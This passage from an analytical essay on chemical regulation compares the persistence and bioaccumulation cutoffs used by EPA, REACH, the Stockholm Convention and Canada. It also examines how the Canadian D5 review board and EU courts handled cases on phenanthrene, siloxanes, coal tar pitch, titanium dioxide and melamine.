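The comparison also depends on how an agency estimates missing half-lives. In 1999, EPA suggested assuming, for new chemicals without test data, that the half-life in soil equals the half-life in water and that the half-life in sediment is four times as long. On that assumption, a chemical always crosses the sediment cutoff before the water or soil cutoff. A half-life in water of just over 15 days is then enough for EPA's lower tier, because the estimated half-life in sediment is about two months. The equivalent figure is 30 days for PBT under REACH, about 46 days for Stockholm and about 91 days for Canada, which is six times EPA's figure.

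### Where the numbers came from

The cutoffs go back to research on chemicals such as DDT and PCBs. In *The origin and evolution of assessment criteria for persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals*, Matthies, Solomon and colleagues (2016) found that regulators had used laboratory data on neutral, fat-soluble substances as their reference, and that some of the original reasoning had since become obscure. They concluded that both science and policy aims shape the criteria.

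Canada chose its figures first. In the early 1990s the government asked an independent group of scientists for criteria to identify the *most* persistent and bioaccumulative substances, which it intended to eliminate, so the scientists chose restrictive values. The government received nearly 100 submissions during public comment, revised the policy and criteria, and adopted them in 1995. The half-lives of 182 and 365 days therefore reflect the purpose of the criteria, and the scientists would probably have chosen lower figures for a different purpose.

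In 1998 European and North American governments agreed on a protocol on POPs under the UN's convention on air pollution, which set a two-month cutoff for half-life in water. That October an expert group met in Bangkok to draft criteria for what became the Stockholm Convention. According to EPA's account of the meeting, the experts left two pairs of figures in brackets, which negotiators use to mark unsettled wording. The proposed cutoffs were two or six months for half-life in water and 4 or 5 for log Kow. EPA treated those log Kow values as roughly equal to BCFs of 1,000 and 5,000.

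The final text of the Stockholm Convention takes cutoffs from both ends of the range. The two-month half-life in water lets more chemicals through to review, while the log Kow of 5 and BCF of 5,000 let fewer through. This looks like a compromise, although the negotiators may have copied the two months from the 1998 protocol.

The higher figures are based on a limited kind of data. EPA wrote that regulators had chosen six months and 5,000 "solely or primarily to isolate substances already widely acknowledged to be POPs". Cutoffs chosen this way will correctly identify DDT and hexachlorobenzene, but they don't show the level at which a chemical starts to be dangerous, because nobody compared harmful and harmless chemicals on either side of them. They are also likely to work badly for chemicals unlike the ones regulators started from, as they did for PFOS.

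EPA had to defend its lower cutoffs when companies complained that two months for persistence and 1,000 for bioaccumulation had little scientific support. It conceded that no "bright line" made either number the best one. It pointed out that other bodies' cutoffs clustered around one to two months and six months for persistence, and around 1,000 and 5,000 for bioaccumulation. But agencies that borrow from one another will end up with similar cutoffs whether or not the figures are good. EPA also argued that laboratories run long-term toxicity and bioaccumulation tests for up to about two months, so a chemical that lasts that long can show its effects in them.

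EPA's best evidence was a case from 1990. A company had applied to make a group of chemicals called alkylated diphenyls, whose estimated half-lives in water were well below six months but possibly above two months. EPA limited their use to sites where the concentration in water would stay at or below 1 microgram per litre. It also warned the company of a possible long-term risk, which it could not quantify because its assessments usually covered only one year of releases. In 1998, monitoring found the chemicals in fish fillets and sediment downstream. With a two-month cutoff, EPA would probably have demanded a proper persistence test at the start. The case is good evidence against a six-month cutoff for new chemicals, but it supports a three-month cutoff nearly as well as a two-month one.

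The EU's figures seem to come largely from its earlier guidance. Moermond and colleagues found only small differences between the REACH criteria and those in EU guidance from 2003. The BCF cutoff of 2,000 for PBT falls outside both clusters that EPA found.

### Siloxane D5 and the Canadian Board of Review

Canada tested one of its cutoffs in an unusually public review of D5, a close relative of D4 and an ingredient in deodorants, shampoos and silicone polymers. After a screening assessment in 2008, the government proposed adding D5 to its list of toxic substances. The silicone industry objected and asked for a board of review, an independent panel that re-examines the danger. The minister appointed three scientists, John Giesy, Keith Solomon and Sam Kacew, who reported in October 2011. The board was the first of its kind to hold a substantive hearing, according to Mondaq's *Report of the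 Board of Review for Siloxane D5* (2011), an account by the industry's lawyers.

The Siloxane D5 Board of Review's *Executive Summary* agrees with the government that D5 exceeds the cutoff for persistence, but disagrees on bioaccumulation, concluding that D5 is below that cutoff. This is surprising because ECHA (2015) describes fish tests with fat-adjusted BCFs of about 10,550 and 11,050, and a kinetic estimate of about 16,000. An ECHA committee found D5 very persistent and very bioaccumulative under REACH (ECHA, 2015).

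The wording of the Canadian regulations may explain part of the difference. Officials may use the BCF only when they cannot determine the bioaccumulation factor. A substance with a bioaccumulation factor below 5,000 therefore does not meet Canada's bioaccumulation criterion, even if its BCF is 16,000. The Board also found that D5 does not become more concentrated from prey to predator, and that animals convert it into silanols, which are more soluble and less risky.

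The Board then considered whether D5 could cause harm. Wherever people release it, most of it ends up in the air, where sunlight-driven reactions break it down, and very little returns to soil or water. Laboratory tests had found no toxic effects in any organism at concentrations up to the limit that water, soil or sediment can hold in solution. Since D5 cannot exceed that limit, the Board thought a harmful concentration was virtually impossible. It considered the few toxicity studies sufficient because D5 has no known specific way of poisoning an organism, and sensitivity to its general effect on cell membranes varies little between species.

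The Board also pointed out that companies had used D5 for more than 30 years and that concentrations were now roughly steady. This is plausible because, if releases are constant, a chemical reaches 90% of its final level after about 3.3 half-lives, so 30 years is long enough for any half-life up to about nine years. But the Board also relied on the steady levels to rule out danger from future uses, while accepting that concentrations would rise in proportion to releases. Its conclusion about the future therefore depends on the solubility argument.

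In February 2012 Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that the government had decided D5 was not harmful to the environment (Environment Canada, 2012).

The Board wrote that exceeding a cutoff for persistence or bioaccumulation only shows that a closer assessment is warranted. It did not take this case as proof that the cutoffs had failed. In 2008 officials had little information on D5 and in most cases had to infer its behaviour from its basic properties or from similar chemicals. By 2011 there were better methods for measuring D5 and more environmental data.

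The law mattered as much as the data, because the test under the Canadian Act is whether a substance is a "danger" to the environment. In a supplement to the 2016 paper, Matthies and his co-authors note that the Act does not define the word, and that legal precedent suggests it means risk, not hazard. They cite the D5 Board for this, but Solomon sat on the Board and co-wrote the paper, so the support is hardly independent. If this reading is right, Canada and the EU could agree on every measurement of D5 and still treat it differently.

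In its *Observations and Recommendations*, the Siloxane D5 Board of Review urged the government to review the regulations regularly as methods improved. In June 2026 the cutoffs were still those of the 1995 policy.

### Policy choices or different purposes

EPA gave the clearest argument for using different cutoffs. Some companies wanted it to use six months and 5,000 in every programme, for consistency. Other commenters wanted it to keep any new chemical over the lower cutoffs off the market until its maker had tested it. EPA refused both. The release inventory only requires factories to publish information, so including a fairly harmless chemical creates some paperwork, whereas banning a harmless chemical costs much more. EPA therefore used the lower cutoffs for reporting and testing, and the higher ones for bans. Kaplow and Diver recommend weighing errors in this way.

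The argument works well within EPA but poorly across the four regimes. A chemical that meets Stockholm's screening criteria or Canada's cutoffs only gets more study. By EPA's reasoning, both regimes should have low cutoffs, but theirs are among the highest. REACH has lower cutoffs, although a chemical that meets them can go straight onto the Candidate List.

Stockholm makes up for its high cutoffs with open clauses, and Canada partly does so by accepting either persistence or bioaccumulation. But Canada's cutoffs seem to be carried over from an earlier purpose. Scientists chose them to identify the worst chemicals for elimination, and the 1999 Act then used the same figures to decide which of 23,000 substances needed an initial review.

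Cutoffs can differ even when their purposes match. Canada's policy of virtual elimination and the Stockholm Convention both target the worst persistent pollutants, and both use a BCF cutoff of 5,000. But Canada's cutoff for half-life in water is 182 days, while Stockholm's is two months. Neither chemistry nor purpose explains this threefold gap, which probably reflects who took part in setting the cutoffs and what they would accept. EPA called the choice of screening criteria "a policy decision", guided by the scope of the negotiation or regulation. That seems right, because the purpose narrows the range of sensible figures but people still have to pick one.

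An agency can also change the effect of a cutoff without changing the number. In November 2023 the campaign group EDF (2023) accused EPA of abandoning its 1999 policy by requiring that a new chemical have expected releases to the environment, as well as being persistent and bioaccumulative. EDF argued that the old policy set no minimum level of exposure, because even very small releases of such chemicals can do harm. The criteria in the table contain no such minimum, but EPA had also written in 1999 that it would consider expected use and release when deciding what controls to impose. The dispute was over whether exposure should help determine if a chemical enters the PBT category or be considered only afterwards.

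## Phenanthrene and the siloxanes: EU courts on how a number and other evidence combine

The temperature of a test can also change the effect of a cutoff. In December 2018 ECHA put phenanthrene, a compound in coal tar and petroleum, on the Candidate List as very persistent and very bioaccumulative, although its half-life in the decisive test was below the cutoff. Six months earlier it had listed three siloxanes, D4, D5 and D6, despite some studies that suggested they do not build up along food chains. Oil and silicone companies challenged the listings in court and lost. The judges had to decide what Annex XIII of REACH requires when its numerical cutoffs conflict with the rest of the evidence.

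### What the courts check

A company that objects to a listing can ask the lower of the EU's two courts to annul it. The judges give ECHA broad discretion on complex scientific questions, such as whether a chemical is persistent, rather than deciding these themselves. They intervene mainly when ECHA has made a manifest error of assessment, meaning a mistake serious enough to make its scientific conclusion implausible. Choosing one side in a real scientific disagreement is not a manifest error.

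When ECHA uses this discretion, it must be able to show that it considered all the relevant factors and circumstances, as the General Court restated in the phenanthrene ruling, *Exxonmobil Petroleum & Chemical v ECHA* (2021). Judges can check this without scientific training. If ECHA's experts overlooked an important study, the court can annul the listing without deciding which study was right.

The company has to raise a credible doubt before ECHA needs to answer it. Neither side can rely on evidence that appeared after ECHA's decision, so the judges disregarded a 2019 article from the oil industry's side and two later studies that France submitted in ECHA's favour. A company that loses can appeal to the higher court only on points of law.

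### Phenanthrene at 20°C and 12°C

In 2009, while assessing coal tar pitch, ECHA's committee of national experts concluded that phenanthrene was very persistent in soil. In August 2018, France proposed listing phenanthrene itself, relying mainly on that work. But one laboratory test gave half-lives in soil of 7 to 17 days, while a field study had found a half-life of more than five years. The committee decided it could no longer reach a conclusion about soil.

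It turned instead to sediment, using a summary of new laboratory work that Concawe, an association of oil refiners, had submitted to show that phenanthrene did not last long enough in sediment to meet the criteria. According to ECHA's *Support Document for Identification of Phenanthrene* (2018), the half-lives were 114 to 130 days in one sediment and 116 to 150 days in another, below the 180-day cutoff for "very persistent".

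The laboratory had run the test at 20°C. Under ECHA's guidance, assessors convert such results to 12°C, the average temperature in Europe. They use the Arrhenius equation, a standard formula for how temperature affects the speed of a reaction:

*k* = *A* × e^(−*E* / *RT*)

Here *k* is the rate at which the chemical breaks down, *A* is a constant for the reaction, *E* is the activation energy (the energy barrier the reaction has to overcome), *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin, which is the Celsius figure plus 273. The half-life is 0.693 / *k*, so *A* cancels out when one compares two temperatures:

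half-life at 12°C = half-life at 20°C × e^[(*E* / *R*) × (1/285 − 1/293)]

The activation energy for phenanthrene was unknown, so ECHA's assessors could use only the guidance's default of 65,400 joules per mole. Dividing that by the gas constant, 8.314, gives about 7,866. With the temperatures in kelvin, the difference between 1/285 and 1/293 is 0.0000958. Multiplying the two results gives about 0.75, and e to that power is about 2.12. A half-life of 114 days at 20°C therefore becomes 242 days at 12°C. ECHA also used a simplified equation, which multiplies by about 1.9 and gives a range of 216 to 285 days for the whole study, compared with 242 to 319 days from the full equation.

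The table applies the full equation to the shortest and longest half-lives in the study.

| Temperature | Shortest half-life | Longest half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 114 days | 150 days |
| 18°C | 137 days | 180 days |
| 15°C | 182 days | 239 days |
| 12°C | 242 days | 319 days |

Every value is below the cutoff at 20°C and above it at 15°C, so the choice of temperature decided the result. The activation energy mattered less, because even at 40,000 joules per mole, far below the default, the shortest half-life would be about 181 days at 12°C.

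The 180-day half-life cutoff for very persistent chemicals becomes only about 95 days in a test at 20°C by the simplified equation, or 85 by the full one. Annex XIII does not specify a temperature, only that data be obtained under "relevant conditions". The conversion makes the criterion about twice as strict as intended if its drafters chose 180 days with warm laboratories in mind, but it corrects a bias in the test if they were thinking of real lakes and seabeds. The second reading seems more natural, since the criterion concerns how long a chemical lasts in sediment and most European sediment is colder than 20°C. A fixed temperature also prevents arguments like the one the Stockholm committee had over chlorpyrifos.

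ECHA had some support for its conclusion even without the conversion. At 20°C, one model that separated the sediment from the water above it gave a half-life of 305 days in the first sediment but 116 days in the second, so the unconverted data also supported the opposite conclusion.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil's Belgian chemical subsidiary asked the court to annul the listing, and Concawe supported it. Four of their objections concerned the equation.

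| Objection | The court's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody had validated the equation for hydrocarbons such as phenanthrene | ECHA's guidance applies to all substances, and the companies offered no better model |
| The equation suits simple chemical reactions, and phenanthrene's activation energy is unknown | The activation energy is rarely known, which is why there is a default, and the guidance does not exclude biological processes |
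| The guidance allows only small corrections, to half-lives already near the cutoff | There is no such limit, and 116 days is close to the 120-day cutoff for "persistent" |
| Nine studies at 5 to 22°C showed no link between temperature and half-life | Other test conditions differed too, so nobody could isolate the effect of temperature |

The last objection was the most serious, because it relied on measurements of phenanthrene, whereas ECHA relied on a default. The court's reply is sound, since differences in light, oxygen or nutrients could hide an effect of temperature. But those differences only make the nine studies inconclusive, and don't show that the default is right for phenanthrene. ECHA won on this point because the company had to prove a manifest error, and inconclusive studies could not do that.

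ECHA's document contains evidence that the judges did not discuss. In one experiment, microbes in Antarctic soils converted at most 39% of the phenanthrene to carbon dioxide in 35 days at 22°C, 35% at 12°C and 1% at 4°C. In a later experiment by the same group, the figures were 25%, 12% and 0.5%. The first experiment suggests temperature makes little difference between 22°C and 12°C, while the second is closer to what the equation predicts. Both experiments used soil from a very cold place, and the maximum amount converted is only a rough measure of how fast phenanthrene degrades.

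ExxonMobil and Concawe also argued that the sediment study exaggerated the half-life because its sealed vessels had deprived the microbes of oxygen. The judges pointed out that the companies had submitted the study themselves and could not insist that only their own reading of it was valid. Concawe had told ECHA only that low oxygen was "likely", and its summary contained no warning that the results were unreliable. The summary did mention that the laboratory injected pure oxygen whenever the level fell below 15%. The companies never told the court how much oxygen was present at the start, middle and end of the test.

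ECHA had only a summary of that one study. The court accepted this too, because REACH does not require more than one study or a final report. The judges reasoned that another study is nearly always under way, so an agency that had to wait for all of them could never list anything.

Phenanthrene had also passed a quick screening test, in which microbes broke down 67% of it in 28 days, but had failed another, at 54%. A pass normally ends the assessment, and ExxonMobil argued that it should have here. The General Court treated a pass as a presumption that other evidence can rebut. Annex XIII separates screening information, which experts may consider, from assessment information, which they must consider, and the sediment study was in the second group. A further test, designed for sediment, gave a half-life of 25 days. ECHA had considered that test but given it less weight, and the court did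 not overturn that weighting.

Finally, the companies argued that phenanthrene does not stay in sediment, because some of it moves into the water and then the air, where light destroys it quickly. The court replied that only breakdown within the sediment counts towards a half-life in sediment. This reading follows the wording of Annex XIII closely, but it has the weakness that McLachlan saw in testing each part of the environment separately.

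### Why companies cannot reopen a listing

Another reason the judges let ECHA act on a summary was that ECHA could re-examine the listing, and where necessary would have to, if later evidence showed that phenanthrene was not persistent. Concawe tried this in April 2022 by sending new studies to the European Commission. The Commission consulted ECHA, which replied in November that the studies gave no grounds for revisiting the listing. In December the Commission declined to take the matter further.

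ExxonMobil sued again, and in *Exxonmobil Petroleum & Chemical v Commission and ECHA* (2023) the General Court dismissed the case without considering the new studies. Removing a chemical from the list requires the same procedure as adding one, and only a member state or the Commission can start it. A request from the Commission to ECHA is only a first step, which nobody can challenge in court, so the Commission's refusal to make one can't be challenged either. ExxonMobil objected that this left producers without effective legal protection, but the court answered that it had no power to alter the procedure in REACH.

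The ruling weakens the earlier reassurance, because although re-examination is possible, a company cannot insist on it, however good its new evidence. The court counts anything ECHA did not consider in 2018 as new, so Concawe can submit the same studies again, but it still needs a government or the Commission to act. A false positive can therefore stay on the Candidate List indefinitely unless a public authority takes it up, whereas the Stockholm committee could drop one at the risk profile stage.

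Phenanthrene is not clearly a false positive. The oil industry's weight-of-evidence study, *Can a chemical be both readily biodegradable and very persistent (vP)*, used 101 experimental data points and concluded that phenanthrene is not persistent in water, soil or sediment. It attributed the long half-lives in soil treated with sewage sludge to phenanthrene from combustion, which microbes cannot easily reach. ECHA's document describes a similar effect, but treats it as a reason phenanthrene lasts longer in the environment than in a fresh laboratory sample. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what persistence means, which more data would not settle.

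### Siloxanes and the priority of the BCF

In the siloxane case, by contrast, fish tests had put the chemicals' BCFs above the 5,000 cutoff for "very bioaccumulative". The trade association Global Silicones Council and six manufacturers argued that these tests showed little about what happens in nature.

The tanks contain no sediment, and researchers hold the concentration of the chemical in the water constant. Siloxanes barely dissolve, and a litre of water can hold at most 56 micrograms of D4, 17 of D5 or 5 of D6. In a river or lake they mostly settle into the sediment or evaporate, so the companies argued that fish take them in mainly with food. The companies wanted ECHA to give equal weight to the biomagnification factor (BMF) and trophic magnification factor (TMF), which in some studies showed no build-up, and cited the instruction in Annex XIII to assemble all results "regardless of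 their individual conclusions".

The companies lost in the lower court in June 2021 and again on appeal to the Court of Justice in *Global Silicones Council and Others v ECHA and Others* (2023). The judges agreed that experts must consider all the available information together. But the experts must then compare it with the criteria, and Annex XIII defines bioaccumulation by the BCF alone. So they must first use all the information to decide whether the BCF studies are relevant and reliable. If they are, the BCF takes priority over the food-chain data.

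The companies had also argued that a tank with a constant concentration does not provide "relevant conditions". The judges replied that the phrase refers to whether a test is suitable for revealing a chemical's intrinsic properties. How the chemical behaves after release is a matter for risk assessment, which comes later. On this approach, the evidence that persuaded Canada's review board that D5 was not a danger to the environment has little place in an EU hazard assessment.

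Kokott (2023), in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 20 April 2023*, had advised the court to dismiss the appeal. An advocate general is a member of the court who proposes a ruling before the judges decide. Kokott considered food-chain data "merely an aid" for cases where experts cannot determine the BCF reliably, and thought ECHA had not needed to discuss them. The Court of Justice did not go that far. It said that the priority of the BCF left the weight-of-evidence determination intact, and that the companies were wrong to think the food-chain data had lost all relevance.

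### Does the reasoning hold up?

The court's strongest argument rests on the wording of the criterion. A substance is very bioaccumulative "when" its BCF is above 5,000, and Annex XIII has no cutoff for the BMF or TMF. If food-chain data could override a sound BCF, the 5,000 cutoff would not be binding.

The court's inference from the preamble of Annex XIII is weaker. The preamble says that experts apply the weight-of-evidence determination "in particular" where they cannot apply the cutoffs directly, and the court concluded that a cutoff they can apply directly should normally prevail. But "in particular" doesn't limit the determination to those cases, and the annex also requires experts to put all the results into a single determination. The companies' reading, in which experts assess the BCF and the food-chain data side by side, fits that requirement at least as well. ECHA reasonably replied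 that weighing evidence together doesn't mean giving every item the same weight.

If a relevant and reliable BCF took priority even when it was low, the makers of BCPS, which the EU listed on the strength of field studies, could argue that its BCF of 82 should have settled the matter in their favour. Experts could answer, as they did for PFHpA, that a fish test is not relevant to a chemical that builds up mainly in air-breathing animals. Alternatively, the criterion could be read as making a BCF above 5,000 sufficient but not necessary. This second reading is simpler and would make Annex XIII work like the Stockholm Convention's open clauses, which only widen a criterion. The judges did not have to choose between the two approaches, because the siloxanes had high BCFs.

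The two cases also seem to differ on how closely tests must reflect real conditions. ECHA converted phenanthrene's half-life to 12°C because European sediment is colder than a laboratory, but it did not have to adjust for the fact that fish rarely encounter the siloxanes dissolved in water. In both cases the result favoured listing. A defender of the courts could say that 12°C is a fixed convention for every chemical, whereas the siloxane makers wanted an exception based on how their own chemicals behave. Kokott made a related point when she wrote that hazard tests need standard conditions so that experts can compare substances. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the published conventions as important as the cutoffs, and ECHA writes the guidance that contains some of them.

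### What could outweigh a reliable BCF

A company's best chance is to show that the BCF is unreliable. Under EU test rules, a test in water is acceptable only if researchers can keep the chemical fully dissolved at a stable concentration. According to the rules, this becomes harder when log Kow is above 5 and solubility falls below about 10 to 100 micrograms per litre. All three siloxanes have log Kow values well above 5, at about 7 to 9. ECHA's committee nevertheless found that reliable BCF studies existed, and Kokott noted that the rules allow the test in water even for such chemicals if it works in practice.

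The companies did dispute one correction to the BCF data. Fish grow during a test, which dilutes the chemical in their bodies, so researchers adjust the BCF upwards. The court rejected the companies' objection as too late because they raised it only in their reply to ECHA's defence. Kokott thought it would have failed anyway because it was a difference of scientific opinion.

Food-chain data are much less likely to succeed, because they measure something other than uptake from water. A fish can absorb a chemical until the concentration in its body is 10,000 times that in the water, and a predator that eats the fish can still have a lower concentration than its prey. ECHA's committee gave examples of other substances with a high BCF and a BMF below 1. The companies also complained that they had to prove that siloxanes do not build up in any food chain. The judges denied this, but accepted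 that a lack of build-up in one food chain does not rule it out in others. According to Kokott, food-chain data would have to refute the BCF results, and it is hard to see how they could do so without exposing a fault in the tests.

Phenanthrene would have raised the same question if ExxonMobil had challenged that part of the listing. Its TMF was 0.34, 0.43, 0.82 and 1.27 in four food-web studies, so only one showed magnification. ECHA still called it very bioaccumulative, citing BCFs of up to 6,118 in fish and 71,077 in Arctic copepods (tiny crustaceans). Eight other fish studies, submitted during the consultation, gave lower BCFs, from 76 to 1,954. The French authorities had not evaluated the reliability of these eight studies in detail, but ECHA concluded that the lower BCFs did not undermine the higher ones.

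A company might have done better to attack that gap than to argue about the TMF. After these rulings, experts weigh the evidence mainly to check whether the number is sound, and they have little room to overrule a sound one. But ECHA still has to consider the other evidence. The courts will probably accept the result if it reads the food-chain studies and gives them little weight, but it risks losing the case if it ignores them.

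## Coal tar pitch and titanium dioxide: hazard findings that EU courts annulled

The European Commission has lost two cases because its expert advisers left a relevant fact out of their reasoning. One concerned coal tar pitch, the black solid left over from distilling coal tar, and the other titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, plastics and toys. Both arose under the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals, under which a government proposes a hazard class, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment gives an opinion, and the Commission decides.

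### Pitch and the 25% threshold

In 2010 the Netherlands proposed classifying pitch as very toxic to aquatic life, among other hazards. Companies had tested this by mixing pitch with water and exposing aquatic organisms to the substances it released. The committee thought this was the best method in principle, but it could not use the results because the laboratories had tested only one dose and had not used ultraviolet light, which makes some of the constituents more toxic.

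The committee turned to a fallback in the law, the summation method, which classifies a mixture from its ingredients:

sum of (concentration of each constituent × its M-factor) ≥ 25%

For the two most severe categories of aquatic hazard, only constituents that are themselves in those categories count towards a mixture's classification. Each constituent's percentage is multiplied by its M-factor, which rises tenfold for each tenfold increase in toxicity. A constituent that makes up 0.3% of a mixture and has an M-factor of 100 therefore contributes 30%, which is enough by itself to classify the mixture.

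The committee had sufficient data on 16 constituents of pitch, all from the same chemical family as phenanthrene. They make up 9.2% of its weight, and the weighted sum of their concentrations was 14,521%, or 581 times the threshold. The Commission adopted the classification in 2013.

The General Court annulled the hazard finding for coal tar pitch in its *Judgment of the General Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2015). The method behind the finding assumes that the constituents dissolve completely, but at most 0.0014% of pitch dissolves in water. The committee's background document contained that figure and a warning that the assumption would probably overstate the toxicity. Neither the Commission nor ECHA could show the judges that anyone had taken the low solubility into account.

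The Commission lost its appeal in *Commission v Bilbaina de Alquitranes and Others* (2017). The Court of Justice found the sum unreliable because the assumed solubility exceeded the real one by a factor of about 71,000, while the sum exceeded the threshold by a factor of only 581.

A rough correction for solubility divides 14,521% by 71,000, which gives about 0.2%, far below the 25% threshold. A correction more favorable to classification assumes that everything that dissolves comes from the 16 constituents, which have an average M-factor of about 1,580. That gives 0.0014% × 1,580, or about 2.2%, which is still below the threshold. Neither figure proves that pitch is safe for fish, because the part that dissolves could contain more of the most toxic constituents. The judges did not decide whether pitch is toxic.

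### Why following the formula was not enough

The Commission had calculated the total correctly. It argued that the law gave it no discretion once the total reached 25%, and that solubility was not a factor in the formula. It also argued that the toxicity figures for each constituent already accounted for solubility indirectly. This argument is weak, since those figures describe how harmful a constituent is once it has dissolved, not how much of it dissolves out of the pitch.

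The Court of Justice replied that the law allows the Commission to consider other factors. The Commission must apply the method "where appropriate" and use "all available data". The EU had also copied these rules almost word for word from a United Nations system. According to that system's guidance, rigid criteria cause difficulties for complex mixtures. The Commission therefore had to examine any other relevant factor "carefully and impartially".

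The court added that applying the formula mechanically can also understate a danger. If chemists can identify only a few of a mixture's constituents, the sum will be too low because it leaves out the rest, however toxic they are. The duty to look beyond the formula can therefore hurt manufacturers as well as help them.

In Schauer's terms, the Commission defended the 25% threshold as an entrenched rule, and the court treated it as a presumption. This fits the later siloxane ruling, in which a BCF prevailed only after experts had checked its relevance and reliability. Nobody had made an equivalent check on the sum for pitch.

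The classification was due to apply from April 2016, and the vice-president of the Court of Justice refused the companies' request to suspend it during the appeal.

### The rats and the density of titanium dioxide

France proposed in 2016 that the EU classify titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. In 2017, ECHA's committee agreed by consensus on the weaker category of suspected carcinogen. The Commission adopted this category for powders in which at least 1% of the particles are 10 micrometres or less in diameter.

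Studies of workers did not suggest a link between titanium dioxide and cancer, though they had methodological limits, so the case for classification depended on animal studies. The committee set out the evidence in ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). In a 1985 study, rats developed lung tumours only at 250 mg per cubic metre of air, a concentration that more than doubled the weight of their lungs. Manufacturers argued that this dose was too high for the result to count.

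In the other study, published by Heinrich and colleagues in 1995, female rats breathed the dust at about 10 mg per cubic metre for 18 hours a day, five days a week, for two years. Of 100 exposed rats, 13 developed adenocarcinomas, a malignant lung tumour, compared with 1 of 217 unexposed rats. The French authorities had given the study a low reliability score, partly because the researchers tested only females and a single concentration that varied during the experiment, but the committee considered it reliable enough.

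Even at this lower dose, the exposed rats took about a year to clear half of a test dust from their lungs, compared with 61 to 93 days for unexposed rats. Immune cells called macrophages normally engulf particles and remove them from the deep lung, but if they take in too many, they lose mobility and the dust stays where it is. *Lung Particle Overload and Lung Cancer* (Driscoll, 2022) describes this overload as typical of high doses of poorly soluble dusts. The manufacturers argued that excessive overload might have caused the tumours, in which case the study would not show that titanium dioxide causes cancer.

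To judge how severe the overload was, the committee used a calculation by the researcher Morrow, who had found that clearance slows markedly when particles fill 6% of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at 60%. Researchers had measured the titanium dioxide by weight, at about 40 mg per rat, so the committee needed its density to convert weight into volume. It used the standard density of individual particles, but very small particles clump together, and the gaps inside the clumps also take up volume.

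The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, gives the density of solid titanium dioxide as 3.79 or 4.13 grams per cubic centimetre, depending on its crystal form. That comes to about 3.85 for the mixture in the rat study. To estimate the effect, the table uses an illustrative total volume of 25 cubic millimetres for the macrophages in a rat's lungs.

| Share of each clump that is empty space | Density (g/cm³) | Volume of 40 mg | Share of macrophage volume |
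|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 10.4 mm³ | 42% |
| 25% | 2.89 | 13.8 mm³ | 55% |
| 50% | 1.93 | 20.8 mm³ | 83% |

On these figures, the same 40 mg of dust is either well below the 60% level or far above it, depending on the density used. The committee treated the density as a technical detail, but it could determine whether the committee's main study was usable.

### Three views of the same omission

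The General Court annulled the classification of titanium dioxide in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). It found that the committee had made a manifest error in assessing the rat study because of the density value it used. It also held that the cancers came from the quantity of particles in the lungs and not from an "intrinsic property" of the substance, as the law requires.

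France and the Commission appealed, and in February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside. According to *Titanium Dioxide* (Kila, 2025), she reasoned that the law makes the Commission the final interpreter of the data where the science is uncertain, and that "the courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". In her view, a court could still annul a choice that was scientifically impossible. The committee had known that the particles clump. She accepted that it had not clearly explained why it still chose the standard density, but thought this did not prove that it had ignored the clumping.

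Kila objects that this would make review almost worthless, since a company can rarely prove that something is scientifically impossible. Kila's law firm, Fieldfisher, is not neutral, because two lawyers on its EU regulatory team had represented the pitch companies.

On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment, although it agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself which density was appropriate. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium* (2025), states that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors in assessing the study. According to Kila, the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that it had taken clumping into account when it chose the standard density, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse this omission.

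The committee noted in its opinion that very small particles tend to form clumps, and concluded that they will settle in much the same parts of the lung as larger ones. It therefore used clumping to work out where the dust lands, but apparently not how much room it takes up. This supports the Court of Justice over Ćapeta, because an expert body can know a fact and still fail to apply it at the step where it matters, and outsiders can only tell whether it did so from a written explanation.

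Ćapeta had also argued that calling one study "decisive" contradicts the weight-of-evidence approach. The court rejected this, because experts who weigh evidence may give some of it more weight. This is sensible, but when an expert body's conclusion depends heavily on one study, a flaw in that study can invalidate the whole finding.

The distinction between choosing the right density and faulting the committee for overlooking clumping has drawn criticism. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux thinks it shows that the Court of Justice is reluctant to review scientific errors openly. *Titanium dioxide* (2025), by the Belgian law firm ALTIUS, makes the related point that judges often cannot identify an error without engaging with the considerations that determine the right answer. Before they can fault the committee for omitting clumping, they have to decide that it is relevant, which is itself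 a scientific judgment. But that judgment is much smaller than choosing a density, and the manufacturers had argued that clumping was relevant.

The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, calls the ruling contradictory and fears it will encourage more industry lawsuits. The Commission could in principle classify titanium dioxide again with better reasoning. For now, the Official Journal's *Notice concerning the harmonised classification of titanium dioxide as Carcinogenic Category 2* (2025) confirms that the EU-wide classification, which France had proposed nine years earlier, no longer applies.

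### Melamine: a judgment that survived

Three weeks before the titanium dioxide ruling, the General Court upheld ECHA's finding on melamine, which depended even more on expert judgment. In December 2022, ECHA had identified melamine, used in resins for laminates and kitchenware, as a substance of very high concern because of its probable serious effects on health and the environment. REACH sets no numerical cutoff for that ground.

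Producers and users of melamine sued and lost. According to the court's press release, *The decision of the European Chemicals Agency identifying melamine as a substance* (2025), a chemical's properties need not each be capable of causing serious harm, as long as they can do so in combination. ECHA could therefore count melamine's persistence, mobility and potential to travel long distances. The companies also complained that ECHA had denied them a hearing, but the court held that REACH gives them only a right to submit comments.

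The lack of a cutoff did not make ECHA's decision easier to overturn. When judges defer to experts on how to combine several properties, they have little to object to unless a company can point to something the experts missed. Agreement among the experts does not explain the different results either, because the committee on melamine was unanimous and the one on titanium dioxide had also reached consensus.

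The two cases leave the meaning of "intrinsic" unsettled. The General Court read the word narrowly in 2022, and the Court of Justice did not rule on that reading because the other error was enough for annulment. Ćapeta favoured a broad reading that covers hazards arising from a substance's physical form. In a future case, the courts could either uphold or annul the classification of a dust that is harmful only in large amounts.

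### What experts have to write down

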